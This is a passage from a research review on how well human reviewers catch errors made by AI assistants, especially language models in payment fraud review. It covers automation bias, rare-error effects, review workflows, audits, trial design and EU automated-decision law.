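*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) similarly found that when an AI recommendation wrongly contradicted their first judgement, cadets at the United States Military Academy switched to it 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. With a very accurate assistant, rejecting correct advice would reduce accuracy more than automation bias would, because far more of the assistant's verdicts would be right than wrong.

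But experts can be misled too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In 38 of the 560 cases (7%), wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. The 560 cases include those in which the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice was higher. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

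Reviewers who resist bad advice can still miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted (55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest) and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. Correcting every error they caught and wrongly changing every correct rating they disagreed with would have raised accuracy only if the assistant was less than 81% accurate. The LSAT students' rates gave the same limit.

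*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an earlier study in which doctors did worse. They reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught missing information about as often as factual mistakes, which is slightly reassuring for fraud review, where an omission from a case summary might seem much harder to notice than a false statement.

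The study most relevant to fraud review is on cybersecurity, where analysts also work through lists of automatic alerts, many of them false, with little time for each. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify simulated alerts with AI recommendations. Each participant used four kinds of explanation.

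| Explanation | Accuracy | Time per alert | Changed first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 12% |
| Short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 18% |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s | 19% |
| Confidence display with an optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 23% |

People decided fastest with a written rationale, but were more accurate when they could explore what would have changed the verdict. Rajhans found that novices trusted the written rationales too much, while several practitioners hesitated to trust them. The study doesn't report results separately for wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show how often people caught the AI's mistakes. It also had no group without explanations. Each percentage comes from 96 decisions. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

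### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A better assistant makes fewer mistakes, but reviewers may miss a larger share of them. Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

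Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets become rare, people can still tell them from other objects about as well as before, but they demand more evidence before reporting one.

Fraud reviewers mostly judge evidence rather than find objects, but the effect also occurs when people classify things. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, although they knew the proportion in advance. Taking a majority vote slightly increased the miss rate, because each student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to catch it.

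Reviewers are partly right to demand more evidence before rejecting a more accurate assistant's verdict. If an assistant is right 60% of the time, the odds that a verdict is wrong are 40 to 60. If it is right 93% of the time, the odds are 7 to 93, and a reviewer needs evidence about nine times as strong to conclude that the verdict is probably wrong.

An invented example shows how much this can lower the recovery rate even if the reviewer is no less skilled. Suppose a reviewer judges how suspicious each payment seems, and these judgments follow two bell curves, one for fraudulent payments and one for honest ones, with centres 1.5 standard deviations apart. The reviewer checks 1,000 "not scam" verdicts and overrules those where the payment seems suspicious enough.

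| Assistant's accuracy | Reviewer's aim | Wrong verdicts caught | Right verdicts rejected | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Fewest mistakes | 274 of 400 (68%) | 92 of 600 (15%) | 78% |
| 93% | Fewest mistakes | 12 of 70 (16%) | 6 of 930 (1%) | 93.5% |
| 93% | Lowest cost | 32 of 70 (46%) | 52 of 930 (6%) | 91% |

With the better assistant, the reviewer who tries to make the fewest mistakes catches only 16% of the wrong verdicts and raises accuracy by half a percentage point. A firm could wrongly conclude from that 16% that the reviewer had become careless.

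The last row uses the costs at Amarasinghe and colleagues' merchant, where a missed fraud costs 3 times the payment's value and declining an honest payment costs 0.8 times. At these costs, the reviewer should overrule the assistant much more often. This makes the team less accurate than the assistant alone, but it cuts the total cost from 210 times the value of a payment, if the reviewer accepts every verdict, to about 154. A fraud reviewer can therefore be worth having without meeting the condition for adding accuracy.

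The most expensive errors, missed frauds, can be much rarer than the assistant's overall accuracy suggests. In 1,000 payments from that merchant's review band, 150 are fraudulent. If an assistant is right about 93% of the fraudulent payments and 93% of the honest ones, it gives about 801 "not scam" verdicts, of which 10 or 11 (1.3%) are wrong, and 199 "scam" verdicts, of which about 60 (30%) are wrong. A reviewer would quickly learn to question "scam" verdicts, but might see 75 correct "not scam" verdicts for every wrong one.

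The effect may be weaker in fraud review than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which it appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right, and fraud reviewers often wait months to find out. But Feedzai's analysts normally got regular feedback, so they may still be susceptible to the effect.

Most of these experiments also involved no computer advice. Kunar (2022) notes in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that correct computer cues help people search for rare cancers, while incorrect cues make their search worse.

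### Effort and time pressure

People check less when correcting an error takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, including some wrong ones, but presented them as coming from an AI. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the rest also had to enter the right one.

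People who had to enter the right figure accepted more of the wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment for this result. However, they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. If a payment firm makes reviewers write a justification whenever they overrule the assistant, they will probably overrule it less often, both when it is wrong and when it is right. That could be expensive if missed fraud costs much more than a wrongly declined payment.

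The type of error made a much bigger difference. People caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions. In a fraud case, a reviewer would probably notice that the assistant had copied the wrong amount, but might not notice that it had applied the wrong definition of a suspicious payment.

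Two things that might have made people more careful had no clear effect. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, although it was only £0.75. People who saw three wrong figures at the start were no better at catching later errors. People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors, but the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so these people may differ from the others in other ways. Participants spent almost the same time on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so a firm couldn't have found the missed errors by looking for rushed decisions.

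Some skipped checks make economic sense. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a simple rule, in which checking everything pays only if

error rate > cost of checking / cost of an error that gets through

In its example, a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so checking saves time if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. For a $100 payment at Amarasinghe and colleagues' merchant, a missed fraud costs $300. A five-minute check by an analyst who costs $30 an hour costs $2.50, so it saves money if more than 0.8% of "not scam" verdicts are wrong. At an error rate of 1.3%, the check is worth doing. But if the analyst would recognise only half of the frauds, the threshold rises to 1.7% and the check is no longer worth doing. For a $1,000 payment, it would still save money by a wide margin.

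Time pressure makes people rely more on the assistant. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images, and under it the pathology experts moved their estimates closer to the AI's. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements no more often than it did without the limit, but the resulting errors were larger. These results are hard to apply to fraud review, where a reviewer either approves a payment or doesn't, and can't move part of the way towards the assistant's answer. Pix allows transfers to be held only for a short time, so a reviewer with a long queue might have no time to look beyond the assistant's summary.

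### Payment reviewers

Nobody appears to have published a follow rate or a recovery rate for payment reviewers who use a language model. The nearest evidence comes from Feedzai's experiments, but those showed analysts scores and lists of features rather than verdicts they could accept or overrule.

Even basic figures on unaided reviewers are scarce. For their simulator of Brazilian payments, Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume that an analyst wrongly refuses 3% of the legitimate transfers the bank holds for review. In the more realistic of Feedzai's experiments, analysts declined between 8% and 19% of legitimate payments, depending on what they were shown. The two jobs differ, but the 3% assumption may be too low.

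The Feedzai results suggest a rough limit on recovery. Those analysts declined 48.6% of the frauds when they had only the payment data. A reviewer of similar skill who completely ignored wrong "not scam" verdicts would therefore catch about half of the frauds behind them, and probably fewer, since frauds the assistant misses are likely to be harder than average. To catch more, a reviewer free of automation bias would still need better evidence, which a good assistant might supply even when its verdict is wrong.

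A payment firm could measure recovery on its own cases. To estimate the recovery rate for missed frauds to within ten percentage points, it would need about 96 wrong "not scam" verdicts. If the assistant produces 10 or 11 of these in every 1,000 payments, the firm would have to collect about 9,100 reviewed payments and find out which were fraudulent.

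## Which ways of organising review help people catch errors?

Reviewers are likely to catch more errors if they see an assistant's evidence without its verdict, at least when the assistant is unsure. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on payment reviewers, so most of the evidence comes from studies of fact-checking and medicine. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the system is. Explanations and confidence scores are in the second group and have had mixed results, so the arrangements below are mostly meant to make people think before they accept an answer.

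### Deciding before seeing the verdict

In a payment queue, the reviewer would study the payment, enter an answer, and only then see the assistant's answer and choose whether to change their own. With both answers on file, the firm could calculate how often reviewers switch to the assistant's answer, a common measure of reliance according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

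Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. These are the results for the findings on which experts usually agree:

| When the radiologists saw the AI's answers | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
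|---|---|---|
| From the start | 96% | 62% |
| After deciding | 94% | 66% |

Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, deciding first raises accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a third of the time. The radiologists who decided first changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. Since the AI alone was more accurate than they were (94% versus 90% across all findings), they ignored a lot of good advice. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so deciding first did not take longer.

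Doctors were more willing to change their minds in a trial with a language model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who consulted the model before making their own diagnosis scored 85%, while those who made their own diagnosis first scored 75%, rising to 82% after they saw the model's answers. The difference between 85% and 82% wasn't statistically significant. Consulting the model second took 57 seconds longer on cases of about ten and a half minutes, which wasn't significant either, but excluding six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions increased the gap to a significant 92 seconds.

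The model in the trial was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. When it was given those answers, its own list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it wasn't. A payment firm should therefore generate and store the model's verdict before the reviewer enters a decision, because the model could otherwise repeat the reviewer's mistake and appear to confirm it independently.

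### Showing evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, is the most useful test of this question. The researchers built an assistant that fact-checked sentences written by Gemini. It searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. For the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest, the researchers showed different parts of its work to separate groups of online workers, averaging 72 people each.

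| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Of the nine kinds of assistance, only search results with quotations raised overall accuracy significantly. The quotations helped people when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

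In payment review, the screen might show the age of the receiving account, the customer's messages and earlier disputes, each linked to the original record, with no label or argument. This wouldn't protect a reviewer from omissions, because the assistant would still choose what to show.

Hiding the verdict also led people to make more mistakes when the assistant was right. At the rates in the table, showing the evidence alone gives higher accuracy only if the assistant is right less than about 74% of the time. The merchant in Feedzai's experiments loses 3 times the payment's value for a missed fraud and 0.8 times for a wrongly declined payment. At those costs, hiding a "not scam" verdict saves money as long as such verdicts are right less than about 91% of the time. Fact-checkers' rates won't apply exactly to fraud analysts, but the calculation suggests hiding the verdict in uncertain cases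 and showing it in easy ones.

The evidence no longer helped once the workers had more practice. In a later round, their unaided accuracy on these sentences was 74.1%, and seeing everything, including the assistant's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Professional fraud analysts have far more practice than these workers, so they may gain little from evidence they could have found themselves.

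Every kind of assistance also slowed people down, and search results alone slowed them most. The delay could be a serious problem in a queue where analysts spend about 40 seconds on each payment.

### Showing reasons on both sides

Google's payment assistant lists the reasons for and against fraud before giving its verdict. Jain and colleagues tested a stronger version, in which people saw two complete analyses arguing for opposite answers. Their accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of all ten groups, although not significantly below the 67.3% accuracy of people working alone. The opposing arguments didn't help people when the assistant was right or mislead them when it was wrong.

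This version had twice as much text as the next longest, so people may have stopped reading. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with science and mathematics questions, people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, so showing both sides may work better with shorter text. A payment firm could try showing one strong reason on each side, each with a link to the record behind it.

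### Sending each case to the right decision-maker

A firm can also have people review only the cases where the assistant is less confident. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's answer when its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote for the rest. This gave 89.3% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. When the people also saw the quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences. The arrangement also took a lot of labour, since five or six people judged each sentence.

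In fraud review, the choice should depend on cost as well as confidence. In the more realistic of Feedzai's experiments, analysts who saw only the payment data missed 51.4% of frauds and declined 18.7% of honest payments. If p is the probability of fraud, their decisions cost the merchant, as a share of the payment's value,

3 × 0.514p + 0.8 × 0.187(1 − p)

Automatic approval costs the merchant 3p on average, where p is the probability that the payment is fraudulent, and automatic refusal costs 0.8(1 − p). If wages and escalation are left out, review by analysts is the cheapest option only when p is between about 9% and 30%. Outside that range, review would cost the merchant more than the cheaper automatic decision, unless the analysts had better evidence or made fewer mistakes on such payments.

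Learning to defer is a method for making this choice case by case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe Feedzai's version:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. Another model learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about a case like this one.
3. Both models give more weight in training to the more expensive kinds of mistake.
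4. An optimiser assigns a whole batch of cases at once, so that no analyst gets more than they can handle.

The last step matters because the best analyst can't take every case. Suppose two analysts have time for one payment each, and these are their chances of getting it wrong:

| | $100 payment | $1,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 10% | 12% |
| Analyst B | 30% | 15% |

A is better at both. Giving A the $100 payment produces fewer expected errors (0.25) than giving A the $1,000 payment (0.42). But if an error costs the value of the payment, A should take the $1,000 payment, because the expected cost is then $150 instead of $160.

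Alves and colleagues tested the method on simulated bank account applications with nine simulated analysts. At the main cost ratio, it cut the cost of mistakes by 15% in one setting and 9% in another, compared with random assignment. When wrongly rejecting an honest applicant had a very low cost, the method did no better than random assignment in one of the two settings. Real analysts' mistakes are probably harder to predict than those of simulated ones, especially when labels are missing.

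The method adds almost no review time, because the optimiser takes at most a minute. But Zeimarani and colleagues point out that such research leaves out deadlines. On an instant payment system, a held transfer might go through while it waits for the best-suited analyst.

Giving the best analyst all the hardest cases will also raise that analyst's error rate, which may make them look worse than their colleagues. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that the firm can compare analysts fairly.

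### Using another model as the checker

Some firms have a second language model check the first one's work before a person sees it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five models in this role. Each model had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one. The researchers changed only the accompanying procedural trace (a written account of the steps the first model reportedly took) and whether each review named the restaurant it was about. The study did not test people or payments.

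Across 4,551 judgments, the checkers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of trace detail, partly because the evidence of the error was always on the screen. But detailed traces led some of them to reject more correct work. When the reviews didn't name the restaurants, the checkers rejected an average of 39% of correct recommendations with no trace and 60% with a detailed one. For the most susceptible model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the share rose from 58% to as much as 98%. Two Claude models changed much less.

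Naming the restaurant in each review considerably reduced wrong rejections, but the three susceptible models still rejected more correct recommendations as the trace became more detailed. Qwen was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so a firm couldn't have used its confidence to filter out these mistakes.

False alarms like these are a bigger problem when real errors are rare. In 1,000 verdicts of which 13 were wrong, giving the checker a detailed trace instead of none would add about 207 needless rejections and catch less than one extra error, if the average rates held. If every rejection went to a person, the extra rejections would add to the work of the reviewers the checker is meant to help. Firms should give the checker labelled evidence and a short trace, and measure how much correct work it rejects.

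### Finding out what reviewers miss

Because labels come late or never, a firm has to create some of its own evidence about reviewers' mistakes.

A firm can test reviewers by hiding old frauds in the queue, along with the assistant's wrong verdicts on them. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to a scan of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards whether they spotted it. Some evidence suggests that this kind of practice helps. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, tested 125 new American screeners on simulated bags. The screeners found more threats when half the bags contained one and they received feedback. When threats became rare again, they still did better than they had at first.

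Test payments need plausible dates and working links to account records, or reviewers will recognise them. The firm should also insert old honest payments, so that an old-looking case isn't always a fraud. About 100 test frauds take only about an hour to review at 38 seconds each. Too many test frauds would make wrong verdicts unusually common, and reviewers would probably catch a larger share of those verdicts than they normally do.

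In a **blind second review**, a colleague decides the same case without seeing the assistant's verdict or the first reviewer's decision. If both reviewers can see the assistant's answer, they may agree because both copied it. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start agreed with each other slightly more than those who did not (0.55 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement), but were almost equally accurate. Blind reviews double the time spent on the sampled cases, and two people can still miss the same fraud.

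In a **random audit**, people check a random sample of the payments that the system approved automatically. Deng simulated this on real online card payments, allowing automatic approval only where the audits showed that fraud was probably below 2%.

| Share of payments audited | Share of all payments that people had to review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

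When the firm audited too few payments, it lacked the evidence to approve many automatically, but too many audits took up the reviewers' time. Stricter limits on the share of cleared payments that are fraudulent require far more audits. To be 95% confident that this share is below 0.1%, a firm needs to audit about 3,000 cleared payments and find no fraud.

Deng's simulation assumes that audits are always correct. In one example, 85 of 6,643 audited payments (1.3%) were fraudulent, which was low enough for automatic approval. If real auditors recognised only half of the frauds, as Feedzai's analysts did, a measured rate of 1.3% would imply a true rate of about 2.6%, which is above the limit for automatic approval. Firms should therefore use customers' later disputes to correct their audit results.

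To create a control group, the firm sends a random share of ordinary cases to reviewers without the assistant, while the assistant records its verdicts in the background. This shows whether reviewers would have caught the assistant's mistakes without it. It is the only one of these methods that measures the assistant's effect directly, but the firm loses the time the assistant would have saved on those cases.

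### A trial that measures errors, money and time together

A large payment firm could settle much of this with one trial that randomly assigned analysts to work with no assistant, with its verdict and rationale, or with its evidence alone. The assistant would assess every payment, even when analysts couldn't see its output. The firm would add known frauds that the assistant had wrongly cleared, at a rate of 1 in 100 payments, and some old legitimate payments to disguise them.

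The main result would be the recovery rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% between two groups, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385 test frauds

This assumes that every decision is independent, but decisions by the same analyst tend to be alike. Everett and colleagues planned their trial by counting cases rather than doctors, which doesn't account for this similarity. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of test frauds per analyst and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same analyst. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.05, each group needs about 750 test frauds, or 38 analysts. Each analyst would review 2,000 payments, which would take about 21 hours at 38 seconds per payment.

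With fewer than 20 analysts in each group, no number of payments would be enough at that correlation. A smaller firm could have every analyst work under all three arrangements in a random order, so that differences in skill largely cancel out. But the analysts might carry habits from one arrangement into the next.

The value of missed fraud is harder to measure than the number of missed frauds, because a few large payments can make up most of the total. In one of Deng's card datasets, fraud's share of automatically approved payments was about three times as large by value as by number. If the standard deviation of fraud values is twice their average, measuring by value takes about five times as many frauds as measuring by number for the same precision. The firm can avoid needing the larger sample by choosing test frauds with a probability proportional to their value. The share of these test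 frauds that analysts catch is then an estimate of the share of fraudulent money they catch.

Detecting a change in handling time takes much less data. If times have a standard deviation of 40 seconds, about 1,570 payments per group are enough to detect a difference of 4 seconds, before allowing for differences between analysts. Comparing each analyst's speed with their own speed before the trial would remove much of that variation.

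The firm should also count how often analysts decline legitimate payments. Otherwise, an arrangement that makes them more suspicious will look successful. It can then add up the cost of missed fraud, lost sales, wages and the model, and choose the arrangement with the lowest total. Gabani's checklist for using language models in fraud review also includes the model's cost per decision.

### When assisted decisions become training data

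If a firm uses reviewers' decisions to train its next model, that model can learn the current assistant's mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues' experiment shows how this might happen. Their AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, and the company used the same threshold when the AI helped radiologists label new training images. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20% of the findings it rated between 55% and 59%, but 48% of those between 60% and 65%. The small difference in confidence is unlikely to explain such a large jump, so the flag probably caused most of it. A model trained on these labels would partly be learning from the earlier model's threshold. The jump was smaller, from 25% to 40%, for radiologists who made their own decisions before seeing the AI's answers.

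If an assistant wrongly labels a harmless type of payment as a scam and reviewers correct 30% of those verdicts, the other 70% are recorded as prevented fraud. A new model trained on these records will estimate a 70% risk of fraud for this type of payment. That is above the 21% at which declining becomes cheaper for Feedzai's merchant, so the model will again recommend declining all such payments. The error disappears only if reviewers correct more than 79% of the wrong verdicts.

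A firm can prevent this by recording where each label came from. It can then train mainly on customers' disputes, random audits and decisions made without the assistant, and leave out decisions that only repeat the assistant's verdict.

### When approval counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or authorised by law, and the regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which a law may authorise them. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In its SCHUFA judgment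 of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it to decide whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, a vendor's fraud score or an assistant's verdict could count as the decision if reviewers approve it almost automatically, though this is an inference, because the case was about credit rather than payments. Article 22 is more likely to cover a frozen or closed account than a single declined purchase, which may not affect the customer significantly enough. A high follow rate wouldn't prove that reviewers were approving verdicts without checking them, since they should usually follow an accurate assistant. Records showing that reviewers had time to examine the evidence, and that they overruled wrong verdicts in test cases, would better show that a person had made the decision.
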